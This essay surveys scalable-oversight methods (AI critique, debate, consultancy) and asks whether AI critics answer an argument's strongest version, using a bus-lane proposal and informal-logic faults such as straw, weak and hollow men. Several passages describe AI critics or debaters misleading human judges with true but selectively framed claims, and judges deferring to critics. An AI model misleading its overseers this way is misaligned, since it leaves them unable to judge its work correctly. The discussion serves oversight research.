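# Measuring whether AI critics and debaters engage the strongest version of an argument

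## Why AI critics and debaters are used, and how a badly aimed critique misleads

Companies that build large AI models train them partly on human judgment. People compare a model's answers and say which are better, and the training pushes the model towards answers like those. But if people prefer an answer with a flaw they cannot see, the training rewards the flaw too. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let people supervise AI systems on work they could not reliably check unaided.

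Several of these methods give part of the checking to another AI model, which argues about the work while a person judges. The person only has to recognise a flaw when the model points it out, rather than find it alone. The result then depends heavily on whether the model addresses the argument somebody actually made, in its strongest form, or something easier to refute.

### Three ways to supply a judge with arguments

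In the simplest set-up, one model criticises an answer and a person reads the criticism. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism is that it doesn't mention that the kingdom is in a video game. People given such criticisms found about 50% more flaws. The method assumes that judging a criticism is easier than judging the whole answer, much as confirming a bug in a program is easier than finding it. That seems right for many tasks, but a reader can confirm that a flaw is real and still not know whether it matters.

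Debate adds an opponent. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a zero-sum game in which two models see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this line of argument, not a full list of each place's merits. It can stand in for all the other possible lines only because each side is supposed to have made its best available move at every turn.

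The assumption shows up in the mathematics. For a debate of two statements, Irving and colleagues write the condition for Alice to win as

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question, x is Alice's statement, y is Bob's reply, and H is the judge, who returns 1 when siding with Alice. In words, Alice can make some statement for which the judge sides with her whatever Bob replies. A real debate contains only one reply. If Alice wins against the strongest reply Bob had, the judge also learns something about all the replies he did not make, whereas a win against a weak reply shows only that her statement survives a weak reply.

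*Consultancy* is debate without the opponent, so a single model argues for an answer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. One expert argues for one of two answers, the right one half of the time, and the judge questions the expert before deciding. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where the rater also hears from one unreliable source and may reward what merely sounds true. In a milder version, *open consultancy*, the model chooses which answer to defend. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people in that situation. It is a common one, because a person who uses a language model typically has one model's answer to review, as *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) notes.

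The judge's job is hardest in consultancy, because if the consultant leaves out the best consideration on the other side, only the judge can bring it up by asking questions, and the judge by design knows less than the consultant. Having an opponent seems to help. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that human judges became more accurate after debates but not after consultancies.

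The judge can also be a language model. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), weaker models judged the arguments of stronger ones, standing in for people who supervise systems more capable than themselves.

### The Mill Street proposal

Suppose that somebody writes the following to a city council.

> The city should replace the parking on Mill Street with a bus lane. Buses would run a quarter faster, and most people on the street travel by bus. The street would also be a little quieter.

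This text is a *position*, meaning a claim and the *reasons* for it. The first sentence is the claim. The *main reason*, the one whose loss would weaken the position most, is the gain in speed. The remark about how people travel adds that many of them would benefit from it. Quiet is a minor reason, as the writer signals with "also" and "a little".

A *critique* is a text that argues against a position, and the model or person who writes it is the *critic*. The *target* of a critique is the claim or inference it actually argues against, even if it announces a different one at the start. If a councillor reads the position and a critique and then decides what they think about the bus lane, the councillor is the *judge*. A *grader* scores how good the critique is. The distinction matters because a critique can persuade the councillor and still deserve a very low score.

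Suppose the council asks three AI critics for help. The first writes: "Some residents of Mill Street cannot manage without a car, and nurses drive there to visit patients. A ban on cars would harm these people." The second writes: "Buses are loud when they pull away from a stop, and a bus lane would bring them closer to the houses. Mill Street would be no quieter." The third writes: "Buses on Mill Street lose most of their time at the traffic lights and while passengers pay. Parked cars hardly slow them, so a bus lane would increase their speed by far less than a quarter."

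Grant that every sentence about the car ban is true. Nobody proposed a car ban. Under the proposal people could still drive down Mill Street, and they would lose only the parking. The critic never says that the position calls for a ban, so a fact-checker would find no sentence to mark as false. But the councillor has received this text as a reply to the proposal and will naturally take it that the proposal would shut out cars. (There is a fair objection close by, that some of these people need to park near a particular door. The critic did not make it.)

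The critique describes the proposal accurately and refutes its claim that the bus lane would make the street a little quieter. The buses would still run a quarter faster, and most people on the street would still be on them. But after seeing a critic look for problems with the lane and produce a solid refutation, the councillor could easily conclude that the case for the lane has collapsed, or that less noise was the whole case for it.

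The critique about speed could be wrong, because the parked cars may in fact hold up the buses. Even then, a councillor who looks into it will be examining what the decision depends on, and may learn more from it than from the successful critique about noise.

### How true sentences mislead

Faults such as the straw man mislead by a mechanism that also operates in ordinary conversation. *When intents to educate can misinform* (Powell, Bian and Markman, 2020) explains it using the philosopher Paul Grice's theory. Listeners assume that a speaker will keep to the topic and say as much as the occasion needs, and they fill in the gaps accordingly. In one example, a buyer asks whether a car needs maintenance. The seller knows that it does, but answers that it has always run beautifully. The answer may be true, but it addresses a different question, and the buyer takes it to mean "no". The critique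 of the car ban misleads in the same way.

Powell and colleagues' main case is closer to the critique about noise. The American Diabetes Association ran a web page to correct myths, including the belief that overweight people will eventually develop type 2 diabetes. Its explanation listed other risk factors, said that people unfortunately disregard them, and added that most overweight people never develop the disease. Powell and colleagues say the overall explanation falsely suggested that weight is not an important risk factor. In their experiment, the association's explanations lowered readers' scores on a test of diabetes knowledge. Versions that kept the main content but cut the distractions and put the important point first taught readers something.

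This example supports the point about critiques only by analogy, because it was health advice rather than criticism of an argument, and a few of the original sentences were vague enough to be false on some readings. Still, it suggests that a critique can mislead even when the critic doesn't mean it to, since the association presumably wanted its readers to be well informed. A model that has only learned to produce objections could mislead readers in the same way.

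Safeguards against lying do not solve this problem. Irving and colleagues rest the case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but the critiques of the car ban and of the noise contain no lie. An opponent would instead have to object that the critiques missed the argument. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) makes the general point that even when a debate ends in the correct verdict, the debaters can still choose which true claims to present and how to frame them.

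One rule of the original proposal could reward the wrong critique. Irving and colleagues hold that a debater need only expose a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent gave. Read literally, that rule means the critic who refuted the point about quiet wins the Mill Street debate. The rule lets a debate follow a single line instead of covering every branch, and a debater who expects to lose over one bad point will presumably stop making bad points. It is a sensible incentive in training, but not a sensible way to decide about a bus lane. Irving and colleagues see a related difficulty with arguments that add up several pieces of weak evidence. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it.

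### Questions with no answer to check against

Most councillors would spot the phantom car ban by rereading the three-sentence bus lane proposal. But scalable oversight is meant for work that the judge cannot follow unaided, where the position may run to many pages and the judge may not be able to tell its main reason from its minor ones. The misreading can also be much smaller than an invented car ban. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a position that an AI agent's ability to remember everything makes it *potentially* very dangerous. The critique replies that such a memory does not *necessarily* make an agent dangerous, and offers a harmless agent as proof. The harmless agent may be a good example, but it does not contradict the position.

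There is also some evidence that judges check less when a critic is present. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles. In two of the five pairings, the judge verified the answer far less often once a critic joined, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of as a claim to test. The critic did not help in either pairing. Five pairings is a small sample, but people have a similar habit, known as automation bias, which Recchia and colleagues describe as a tendency to assume a machine's solution is correct and pay too little attention to information that contradicts it.

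When a judge decides wrongly about a program or a sum, somebody can eventually find the mistake by running the code or looking up the result. Cooper and colleagues are concerned with what they call *conceptual* questions, where nobody can realistically obtain an answer and there is no widely accepted method for finding one, though people can make progress by weighing arguments. Whether humans have free will is such a question, but whether a certain chemical causes cancer is not.

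Many practical questions, including the one about Mill Street, combine claims that can be tested with claims that can't. The city could mark out a temporary bus lane and time the buses, which would largely settle the claim about speed. But timing the buses won't settle the value of a faster service to a street that loses its parking. On that part of the question the councillor has only the arguments, so a critic that distorts them distorts all the evidence there is, and no later discovery will show the councillor that this happened.

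The same gap makes badly aimed critiques hard to study. Michael and colleagues, Carro and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues all used questions with known answers so that they could count the judges' errors. It is unclear how far their findings carry over to questions without known answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained models by having them debate before a weaker judge, lists as a limitation that tasks with value judgments or ambiguous correctness "may behave differently". It counts these among the tasks that matter most for scalable oversight. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, argue that much of the work of reducing the risks from advanced AI, including deciding how to govern it, is of this kind. If that is right, people will most want AI critics for tasks where badly aimed critiques are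 hardest to catch.

To tell the three Mill Street critiques apart, an evaluator has to start by writing out the claim each one attacks beside the sentence of the position it is supposed to answer. For the critique about the car ban, the position contains no such sentence. For the critiques about noise and speed it does, so the evaluator next records how much the position would lose if that sentence were false, which is very little for noise and nearly everything for speed. A separate entry records how far the critique refutes its target, and this is the only entry on which the critique about speed might do badly. Recording whether a critique's sentences are true is not enough, because, as Cooper and colleagues warn their raters, a very bad critique can be perfectly correct, for instance when it picks at details. Recording whether the judge was persuaded is not enough either, since the critique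 about noise might persuade a good many councillors.

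## Straw men, weak men and hollow men: the faults a test has to detect

The critique of the car ban and the critique about noise have different faults. Informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies arguments in everyday language, has a name for each and some advice on telling them apart. Philosophers developed it with politicians, newspaper columnists and students in mind, so parts of it need adjusting for an AI critic.

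### What the writer is committed to

Textbooks usually define a *straw man* as a distorted version of someone's argument, attacked in place of the real one. To apply that definition, an evaluator has to know what the real argument is. Walton (1996), in *The straw man fallacy*, identifies a person's position with their *commitments*, the propositions they have taken on through what they asserted, asked or conceded in the conversation so far. An evaluator could in principle list these commitments. A critic commits the fallacy by misstating them and using the error to refute the person.

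Walton borrows three conditions for a straw man from a textbook by Johnson and Blair. The critic attributes a position to someone, that person actually holds a different one, and the critic attacks the attributed position as though the person held it. In Walton's example, Bob takes a moderate position on laws against industrial pollution. Arlene replies that people like Bob want the planet as pristine as it was hundreds of years ago, that this commits Bob to getting rid of private property and manufacturing, and that unemployment would follow. Arlene's mistake is in her premise about Bob, though her last step may be fine, since getting rid of manufacturing probably would cause unemployment.

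Misrepresentation alone does not make a straw man. Some people cite Einstein as having proved that everything is relative, including right and wrong. They misunderstand him, but Walton classifies this as a different error because they want his support and are not trying to refute him. Lewiński (2020), in *Metalinguistic disagreements, underdetermination and the straw man fallacy*, similarly separates setting up a straw man from attacking it. A loaded question can set one up before anyone has argued for anything. So a sloppy summary at the start of a critique doesn't show that the critique is a straw man, because the critic may go on to attack what the writer actually claimed.

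In Walton's sense, a person's commitments depend on what they said and on the type of conversation they were supposed to be having, not on their state of mind. In a critical discussion, where two sides try to resolve a disagreement by argument, the evaluator works out which thesis the speaker was defending, how they qualified it, and what else they said during the discussion. Suppose the person who wrote the Mill Street proposal once said at a brainstorming session that the street would be nicer with no cars at all. Ideas offered in brainstorming don't commit anyone, so the remark does not turn the text before the council into a call for a ban on cars.

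If Bob is in the room, he can tell Arlene that she has misstated his position, although he is still committed to what he said earlier. The writer of a document is usually absent when an AI model criticises it. When the writer is absent, Walton wants evaluators to keep strictly to the existing text and to give the writer the benefit of the doubt where the text can be read in several ways.

Sometimes the text doesn't settle the matter, and Lewiński doubts there is always a "real position" to find. In one of his invented cases, a candidate for head of a university department claims to have written a number of books on the topic. A committee member objects that the candidate is the single or first author of only one. The candidate replies that the number included books with co-authors, a book accepted but not yet out, and a finished manuscript. They disagree about what counts as a book, though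 neither has misquoted the other, and the candidate may never have thought about the question. When the evidence is thin, Walton recommends a conditional verdict. *Annotators*, the people who label critiques for a test, therefore need a way to record that they cannot tell.

### Distortion, selection and invention

In *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, Talisse and Aikin (2006) added a form of the fallacy in which nobody distorts anything. Ribeiro (2008), in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*, distinguishes misrepresenting the strength of an opponent's particular argument from misrepresenting the strength of the opposition as a whole by picking a weak opponent to discuss. Scott Aikin and John Casey added a third form in 2011, as Walton and Macagno (2019) recount in *Diagnosing Misattribution of Commitments*. Aikin and Casey work through an example of each form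 in *Don’t Feed The Trolls* (2014).

Their example of distortion concerns job interviews at the eastern meeting of the American Philosophical Association (APA), which were practically obligatory for applicants. Philo reports that many people want the APA to amend the system because it is expensive, inconvenient and stressful. Sophia answers that completely abandoning the system is hardly desirable, so the suggestion should be rejected. Sophia has replaced "amend" with "abandon" and used an objection to abandoning the system to dismiss the suggestion to amend it.

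A critic can distort an argument's premises or reasoning as well as its conclusion. Walton and Macagno discuss an argument that social policies are inefficient because a number of scientific studies, including a recent one, exposed major faults in them. The attacker finds it funny that anyone would say so "based on just one scientific study", which keeps the conclusion but misstates the evidence for it. In another case, someone explains that a motion failed despite a majority because too few members were present, and the attacker laments that majority rule no longer applies in parliament. The attacker treats a rule with well-known exceptions as if it had none. Walton and Macagno leave open whether distorting the step from premises to conclusion should count as a straw man, but a test of critics has good reason to include it. Cooper and colleagues' critic also dropped a qualification, by answering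 "potentially very dangerous" as if it meant "necessarily dangerous".

A *weak man* is a real but minor or poor argument from the other side, which the critic refutes as if it were that side's best. Aikin and Casey's example is about locavorism, the movement for eating food grown nearby. Serenity argues that local food doesn't depend on fertiliser made with a lot of petroleum, doesn't travel across the country, and sustains local farming economies. Archer replies that the fuel saved on transport is very little, and calls the movement's claims ludicrous. Serenity did make the transport argument, and we can grant that Archer refutes it, but Archer then draws a conclusion about the whole movement without mentioning the point about local economies.

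The example works because Serenity's reasons support the conclusion independently. When each step in an argument depends on the one before, a critic should attack the weakest step, because refuting it removes the support for every step that follows. An evaluator who calls every attack on a small premise a weak man will penalise some of the best criticism.

A *hollow man* is an argument that a critic invents, attributes to vague opponents and then refutes. Aikin and Casey's example comes from a 2012 *Wall Street Journal* column by Peggy Noonan. She wrote that some left-wing men believe their support for abortion rights entitles them to insult women in public life, and she composed a speech for them in which they offer to permit the killing of children up to age fifteen. She named nobody who held this view. Aikin and Casey regard "some say" and its variants as the usual sign of a hollow man.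 The vagueness also protects the speaker from a charge of lying, because nobody can check the claim against a particular person's words.

### How a sound refutation misleads

A weak man can pass every check for accuracy, because the critic may quote the argument word for word and refute it with excellent evidence. It can still mislead readers about the arguments the critic left out. Grice's theory of conversation, which Powell and colleagues used to explain misleading health advice, also explains this effect.

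John Stuart Mill described the mechanism a century before Grice, in a passage that *Saying, meaning, and implicating* quotes. If I tell you "I saw some of your children today", you may conclude that I did not see all of them. The words don't mean that, but you infer it because I would most likely have said so if I had seen them all. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way *conversational implicature*. Mill also noted that the inference depends on your assuming I knew whether the children I saw were all of them.

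A councillor who takes the critique about noise as a refutation of the whole proposal reasons in the same way, assuming that a helpful critic reports the most important problem it found. But a councillor who sees that the proposal rests on speed could draw the opposite conclusion from that assumption, that the speed claim must be sound because the critic would have mentioned any problem with it. Both conclusions depend on Mill's condition that the speaker was in a position to know. A model that received the whole proposal appears to meet this condition, whether or not it weighed the reasons against each other.

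The literature on weak men is mostly about the less informed reader. A comment on *The weak man*, a post on the blog The Non Sequitur, quotes the philosophers' technical paper, which holds that the tactic needs an audience unfamiliar with the opposition's best arguments. Another commenter explained that the tactic does damage because an audience that believes the best opposing argument has been refuted sees no need to wait for a reply. As far as I can find, nobody in this literature discusses the well-informed reader who takes a weak objection as evidence that everything else is sound, though with AI critics that error seems just as likely.

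A critic can prevent both errors with one sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains that a speaker can cancel an implication, for instance by adding "I do not mean to imply" and naming the unwanted conclusion. The noise critic could write, "I have not examined the claim about speed, which matters more." An evaluator can also imagine adding such a sentence to a critique. If it doesn't contradict the critique, the critic only implied that the case had collapsed. It would contradict Archer's reply, because Archer said outright that the movement's claims are ludicrous.

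### When the same moves are harmless

Aikin and Casey describe cases in which people exaggerate, pick out weak arguments or invent arguments without doing anything wrong. In one, a music teacher tells a student that their playing sounds like a tortured cat, a gross distortion that focuses the student's attention on intonation. In another, Brad mentions that the conservative press has offered many arguments against gay marriage, and Angelina recalls a blogger's fear that if it were allowed, nothing would stop him from marrying his box turtle. She picks a very weak argument, but she says it is bad and doesn't present it as the best available. Logic textbooks also contain many invented arguments that few sensible people would make, because students learn the form of a fallacy more easily from them.

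Answering a weak argument can also be a public service. *what are the limits of the weak man* quotes Julian Sanchez's point that the weaker argument is sometimes the more common one. Thomas Aquinas may have offered better arguments for Christianity than most believers rely on, but a critic who wants to address those believers has to address their reasons. *The weak man* likewise finds no fault in defeating a bad argument that somebody actually made, so long as the critic does not claim to have defeated a better one.

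According to Aikin and Casey, these moves are fallacies when they are used to close off an argument too early and to cast doubt on the opponent's competence without good reason. Both criteria suit a newspaper columnist, but an AI critic helping a council has no rival to discredit and gains nothing when the discussion ends.

The idea of closing discussion applies well to AI critics if it means an effect on the reader. The noise critic can lead a councillor to stop thinking about the bus lane without intending to. But a critic who refutes the main reason for a proposal may also end the discussion, and rightly. To decide whether the discussion ended too early, an evaluator has to check which of the writer's reasons remain unanswered.

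The mark about competence is much less useful here. If the mark requires contempt, a polite critic can avoid it and still misrepresent a proposal, even while praising its clarity. If attributing a poor argument to someone is enough, as Aikin and Casey's remarks on the APA example suggest, nearly every straw man has the mark, and checking for it adds almost nothing.

Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, describes a case that suggests a straw man need not be hostile. Susan has left her job because of sexual harassment, at a time when the term did not exist. She gives her father a jumbled account of her reasons. He answers that there are annoying people in every job, and she accepts this and begs for her job back. The father probably lacks the concept too, and there is no audience to impress. Stevens still counts his reply as a straw man, and argues that such cases do special harm because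 the distorted version can replace the person's own understanding of their reasons. People who ask a model to criticise a half-formed draft could be vulnerable in the same way. For AI critics, it therefore makes sense to drop the mark about competence and record any contempt separately, as a matter of tone.

### A checklist for annotators

In *Straw Man Arguments*, Aikin and Casey (2022) hold that straw manning has no logical form of its own. An annotator therefore can't find it by inspecting the critic's reasoning, and has to compare the critique with something outside it. The right comparison depends on the fault. The table splits the weak man in two, because a critic can pick the weakest reason in one text or the weakest advocate of a whole view.

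| Fault | What it looks like in a critique | What the annotator must know | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw man | The target resembles something in the position, but is broader or more extreme, or lacks a qualification | The position | A fair paraphrase; a hollow man |
| Weak man, one text | The critic answers a minor reason accurately and ignores the rest, or declares the whole case refuted | The position, and how its reasons depend on each other | An honest partial criticism; an attack on a necessary premise |
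| Weak man, whole side | The critic treats one poor argument or advocate as typical of everyone who holds the view | The wider literature, and who holds the view | A reply to the argument most people actually hold |
| Hollow man | The critic attributes a foolish view to "some people" and gives no source | Whether anyone holds the view | A straw man or weak man with an unnamed opponent |

The annotator compares the target with the sentence it answers, checking for small words such as "all", "only" and "must". Shared vocabulary is a poor guide to whether a restatement is accurate. In an example that Lewiński takes from Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald, Barbara wants more support for young parents because having a child "means a lot of financial charges". Restating this as "can be a financial weight" changes the words but keeps the point. "Means financial ruin" exaggerates it, and "it only is about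 the money" adds a claim Barbara never made, that money is the only consideration.

If the critic's target matches the position, the annotator asks what would remain of the case without that target, and whether the critic acknowledges the remainder. The annotator needs to search the literature, which can take a long time, only if the critique concerns a wider group than the writer. Scientific American's *Getting Duped*, by Talisse and Yvonne Raley, argues that weak men are harder to detect than straw men, because a distorted view at least resembles the true one, while a listener needs to know much more to think of arguments that a speaker left out. This is true of people listening to the news, but an annotator who has the full position may find the omitted reasons in a minute, provided that the critic was answering that text and not a whole school of thought.

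In an example from the same article, the right label depends on who held the view. In 2005 President George W. Bush said of the troops in Iraq, "We've heard some people say, pull them out right now", and called that a huge mistake. Talisse and Raley classify this as a straw man, since most opponents of the war wanted a withdrawal over several months and, they write, nobody wanted an immediate one. An annotator going by the phrase "some people say" might well have marked it as a hollow man. If a few opponents did want the troops out at once, it was a weak man. The wording of the speech isn't enough to tell which of the three it was. Oswald and Lewiński (2014), in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, make the related point that with such phrases it becomes crucial who these "people" are.

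Annotators should record a vague attribution and leave the label open if they cannot find out what the "people" it refers to believe. Aikin and Casey (2017) state in *Straw man* that the only way to detect a misrepresentation is to know the correct representation, and annotators cannot get that by guessing.

### The checklist on Mill Street

The critique attacks a car ban, but the closest sentence in the position proposes only replacing parking with a bus lane. The critic has exaggerated the loss of parking into the loss of all car traffic, so the label is straw man, with the distortion in the conclusion. A strict annotator could object that Johnson and Blair require the critic to attribute the ban to the writer, and this critic only implies it. The instructions to annotators should specify that implied attributions count, or two careful people will label the same critique differently.

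If the critic had opened with "Some people want every car off our streets", the annotator would have to find out whether anyone in the city wants that. If nobody does, the critique contains a hollow man. If a small campaign group does, the critique contains a weak man, because it treats that group's real view as the view of everyone who supports the bus lane.

The critique about noise is a weak man within one text. Its last sentence claims only that the street would be no quieter, so the one-sentence disclaimer would be consistent with it and would make the critique a fair correction of a small point. The critique might not need the disclaimer as private feedback to the proposal's writer, who knows that the proposal does not depend on reducing noise.

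The critique about speed has none of these faults, whether or not it is right about the traffic lights. It would have one if the critic wrote that a bus lane "will not put an end to delays", because the writer promised that buses would be a quarter faster, not that delays would end.

A critique arguing that most people on Mill Street travel by car is harder to label. It attacks half a sentence that the writer offered in passing. But faster buses are worth much less to the street if few people there ride them, so the remark about how people travel and the claim about speed depend on each other. An annotator who had noted only which reason was the main one would wrongly mark this critique down as another weak man.

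## Choosing which version of the argument a critic must answer

People who want a critic to answer the "strongest version" of an argument may mean different things. Some mean the argument as written, read sensibly. Others mean the argument with its flaws repaired, or the best case anyone could make for the same conclusion. A critique can be excellent by one of these standards and useless by another, so test designers have to choose one before annotators score anything.

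### Four versions of the Mill Street proposal

The writer of the Mill Street proposal promises that buses would run a quarter faster, but does not say whether that means over the whole trip or only on Mill Street. Suppose a bus spends a fifth of its trip on Mill Street. For the whole trip to go a quarter faster, it would have to take 80% of the present time, so the bus would have to cross Mill Street in no time. If the writer meant only Mill Street, the claim is ordinary, and a passenger who rides the whole route would save about 4% of the trip time. A critic could refute the impossible reading in two lines, but whether that refutation deserves credit depends on which version of the proposal the critic had to answer.

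| Standard | What the critic has to answer | On Mill Street |
|---|---|---|
| Text as stated | The literal words, slips included | Buses run a quarter faster, with no limit on where or when |
| Best reading | The most plausible of the readings that fit the wording and context equally well | Buses run a quarter faster on Mill Street itself, at times when parked cars hold them up |
| Repaired version | The writer's own argument after somebody has mended its flaws | A bus lane, plus traffic lights that turn green for buses and tickets that passengers buy before boarding |
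| Best available case | The strongest argument anyone has made for the conclusion, whether or not the writer used it | Perhaps that buses would keep to their timetable, or that cyclists would be safer |

The repaired version is a *steelman*, an opponent's argument improved beyond what the opponent said. People also use the word to mean the best available case for a position, which causes a lot of confusion.

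How well the critique about speed engages the argument depends on which version it must answer. Its author says that buses lose most of their time at the lights and while passengers pay. This addresses the main reason in the best reading. It does very little against the repaired version, because the new lights and tickets deal with those delays. A good critic of the repaired version would ask why the city still needs the lane if the lights and tickets supply most of the speed. The critique is irrelevant to a case built on the safety of cyclists.

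### How much charity a critic owes

The usual advice on choosing a version is to follow the *principle of charity*, the rule that a critic should read an unclear argument in a reasonable or strong way. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where Donald Davidson argued that we cannot understand other speakers at all unless we count them right about most things. But Stevens (2021) points out in *Charity for Moral Reasons?* that people who argue with each other already share a language and most of their background beliefs. Davidson's principle may help to explain how a councillor knows what the writer of an argument for a bus lane means by "bus", but it doesn't establish whether anyone should mend that argument if it is weak.

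Ralph Johnson, in *Charity Begins at Home* (1981), turned the general duty to give the best possible interpretation into four practical instructions. He says a critic should not treat a passage as an argument if it shows no sign of being one and would make a terrible one. The critic should also ignore asides and jokes, supply the weakest premise that will do when the writer left one out, and focus criticism on the most significant flaws.

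Johnson used to give students a newspaper editorial against licensing cats, which said that you can no more license cats than the wind. Many of them objected in earnest that nobody can own the wind. Johnson admitted to a different kind of fault. With a co-author, Johnson had found seven fallacies in a ten-paragraph argument about capital punishment but never said which was the worst. That fails the fourth instruction, as does an AI critic that returns seven objections in no particular order. Johnson suggested ranking flaws by how much of the argument the writer would have to rework if the criticism were fair.

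Charity can also hide an argument's faults. In 1981 senators asked William French Smith, the nominee for US attorney general, about belonging to two clubs that discriminated against women and minorities. Smith replied that membership of an all-male club, the Boy Scouts or the Davis Cup tennis team should not count as evidence of discrimination. A charitable critic could drop the Boy Scouts and the tennis team as irrelevant, but that would leave hardly any argument. Johnson thought that Smith should answer for the comparison. Johnson said of rebuilding sloppy arguments from scratch, "This is not charity; it is welfare!" and proposed reserving full charitable treatment for a fully expressed argument, from a serious arguer, on a serious matter.

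Trudy Govier, in *Uncharitable Thoughts About Charity* (1981), thought that Johnson had restricted the wrong thing. To "give the best interpretation" might mean any of three things. The first is reading carefully, which nobody objects to. The second is building the best argument one can out of the material. Govier would drop this for everybody, serious or not, because it confuses interpreting an argument with constructing one. With enough added premises, a modern philosopher can extract something interesting from the fragments of Heraclitus, but it won't be Heraclitus's argument. The third is choosing the most plausible reading when a text fits several equally well. This is *modest* charity, the rule behind the "best reading" in the table.

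Govier's later *A New Approach to Charity* gives examples of where modest charity applies and where it does not. In one, the president of Atomic Energy of Canada said that deep underground vaults could hold reactor waste safely. "Safely" could mean with no risk or with a small, acceptable risk. The remark fits both readings, so the critic takes it to mean a small, acceptable risk. In another example, somebody writes to a newspaper that Calgary is an unfriendly city because the people at its zoo were unfriendly. The argument is hasty, but the word "because" shows that the writer did make it, so the critic should not improve it.

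Modest charity doesn't always favor one reading, since one may have better premises and another better reasoning. Johnson discusses the remark "She's a redhead, so she's probably quick tempered." The unstated premise might be that most redheaded women are quick tempered, or that most redheads are. The claim about women seems safer because it covers fewer people, but its defender would have to explain why red hair affects women's tempers and not men's. Annotators will probably disagree about such cases whatever instructions they are given. A test can accept critiques of either reading.

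A critic who has to answer the best reading of an argument should say which reading that is, because picking it silently may also hide something the judge needs to know. Govier discusses a columnist who wrote, during the boycott of the 1984 Olympics, that existing nuclear weapons "will not disappear". Readers might accept this because it is plausible for the next ten or twenty years, and come away believing that the weapons are permanent. Govier argues that a critic with a large audience ought to expose the ambiguity. Similarly, a councillor who has been picturing a much quicker trip across town would want to hear that the promise covers only one street.

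Stevens argues that readers have a more demanding duty to assume that a writer has reasons with some merit, at least from the writer's point of view, and to work to find them. Part of the argument is that someone who enters an argument presents themselves as ready to weigh the other person's reasons, so if they make no effort to understand those reasons, they are pretending and failing to respect the other person as an equal. Stevens also argues that misreading harms people who ought to have a say in a decision, because it is like letting them raise a hand in a vote and then not counting it. Stevens rejects Johnson's exemption for sloppy arguers because many people write badly through no fault of their own.

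Stevens is writing about people arguing with each other, and it is unclear whether a model can humiliate anyone in the relevant sense. But the comparison with the uncounted vote seems to apply fully to models. If a council relies on a critique that misread a resident's clumsy letter, the council has not heard the resident, whether a person or a model wrote the critique. A test of critics for public use ought therefore to include some badly written positions.

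Lewiński asks much less of a critic. In Lewiński's 2011 "critique-friendly" approach, how charitable a critic must be depends on how precise the setting's rules of interpretation are and on whether people there expect cooperation or combat. In a rough political argument online, what a textbook would call a straw man may be harsh but reasonable criticism. As Stevens recounts it, Lewiński sees an argument as a contest in which each side is responsible for its own case. On this view, critics who improve the other side's argument are doing their opponent's work, and doing too much of it weakens legitimate criticism. Critics must avoid implausible readings, but they may raise the easiest objection.

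This is reasonable when the other side can answer. Stevens adds that the two sides should be about equally able and should want the truth somewhat more than they want to win. An AI critic that writes to a councillor usually faces no opponent, so if it raises the easiest objection, nobody will repair the argument.

Lewiński's worry is serious for graders, however, because a grader who can always think of a more charitable reading will never judge a critique to be good. Stevens's *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation* describes how people can demand charity to reject an objection without showing why it fails. The critic then has to work out how the argument might survive, or else look unintelligent or mean-spirited.

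### Whether to mend an argument before attacking it

Under modest charity, a critic does not go beyond the text. Jonathan Adler, in *Why Be Charitable?* (1982), gave a reason to go further, drawing on Karl Popper's idea that people find the truth through severe criticism. In a passage Govier quotes, Adler says that stating an argument at its strongest tests it more severely. If the strong version fails, the fault probably lies in the line of reasoning rather than in one person's wording.

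Govier, in *On Adler On Charity*, replied that Adler imagines a single argument with a weaker and a stronger statement, whereas a reader has a text that may express several different arguments. Once a critic has changed the premises, the test shows how well the new premises support the conclusion, which doesn't help someone who wanted to know about the original ones. That is correct, but it only limits what the result means. The council would presumably still want to know if a bus lane with better traffic lights is a good idea, regardless of who suggested the lights.

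The post *Steelman solitaire* recommends steelmanning for this kind of inquiry. Its author thinks many people buy organic food because they assume that natural things are better. A critic who refutes only that assumption may overlook a better reason to buy organic, which is that one company's monopoly on food could be dangerous. The author admits that this may not be why most people buy organic, so the steelman is a poor guide to what they think. The steelman also needs checking, since there may be no monopoly, or buying organic may do nothing to break it.

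Repairs to an argument need a limit. In *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?*, Govier points out that a sufficiently charitable reader can remove every mistake in reasoning by adding a premise that if the stated reasons are true, so is the conclusion. On Mill Street, the added premise would be "If buses would run a quarter faster, most people on the street travel by bus, and the street would be a little quieter, then the city should replace the parking." This makes the argument valid, but it assumes an answer to the hard question, whether faster buses are worth the lost parking, and nobody has defended that answer. Instructions for repairing a position should forbid this move and say how much new material a repair may contain.

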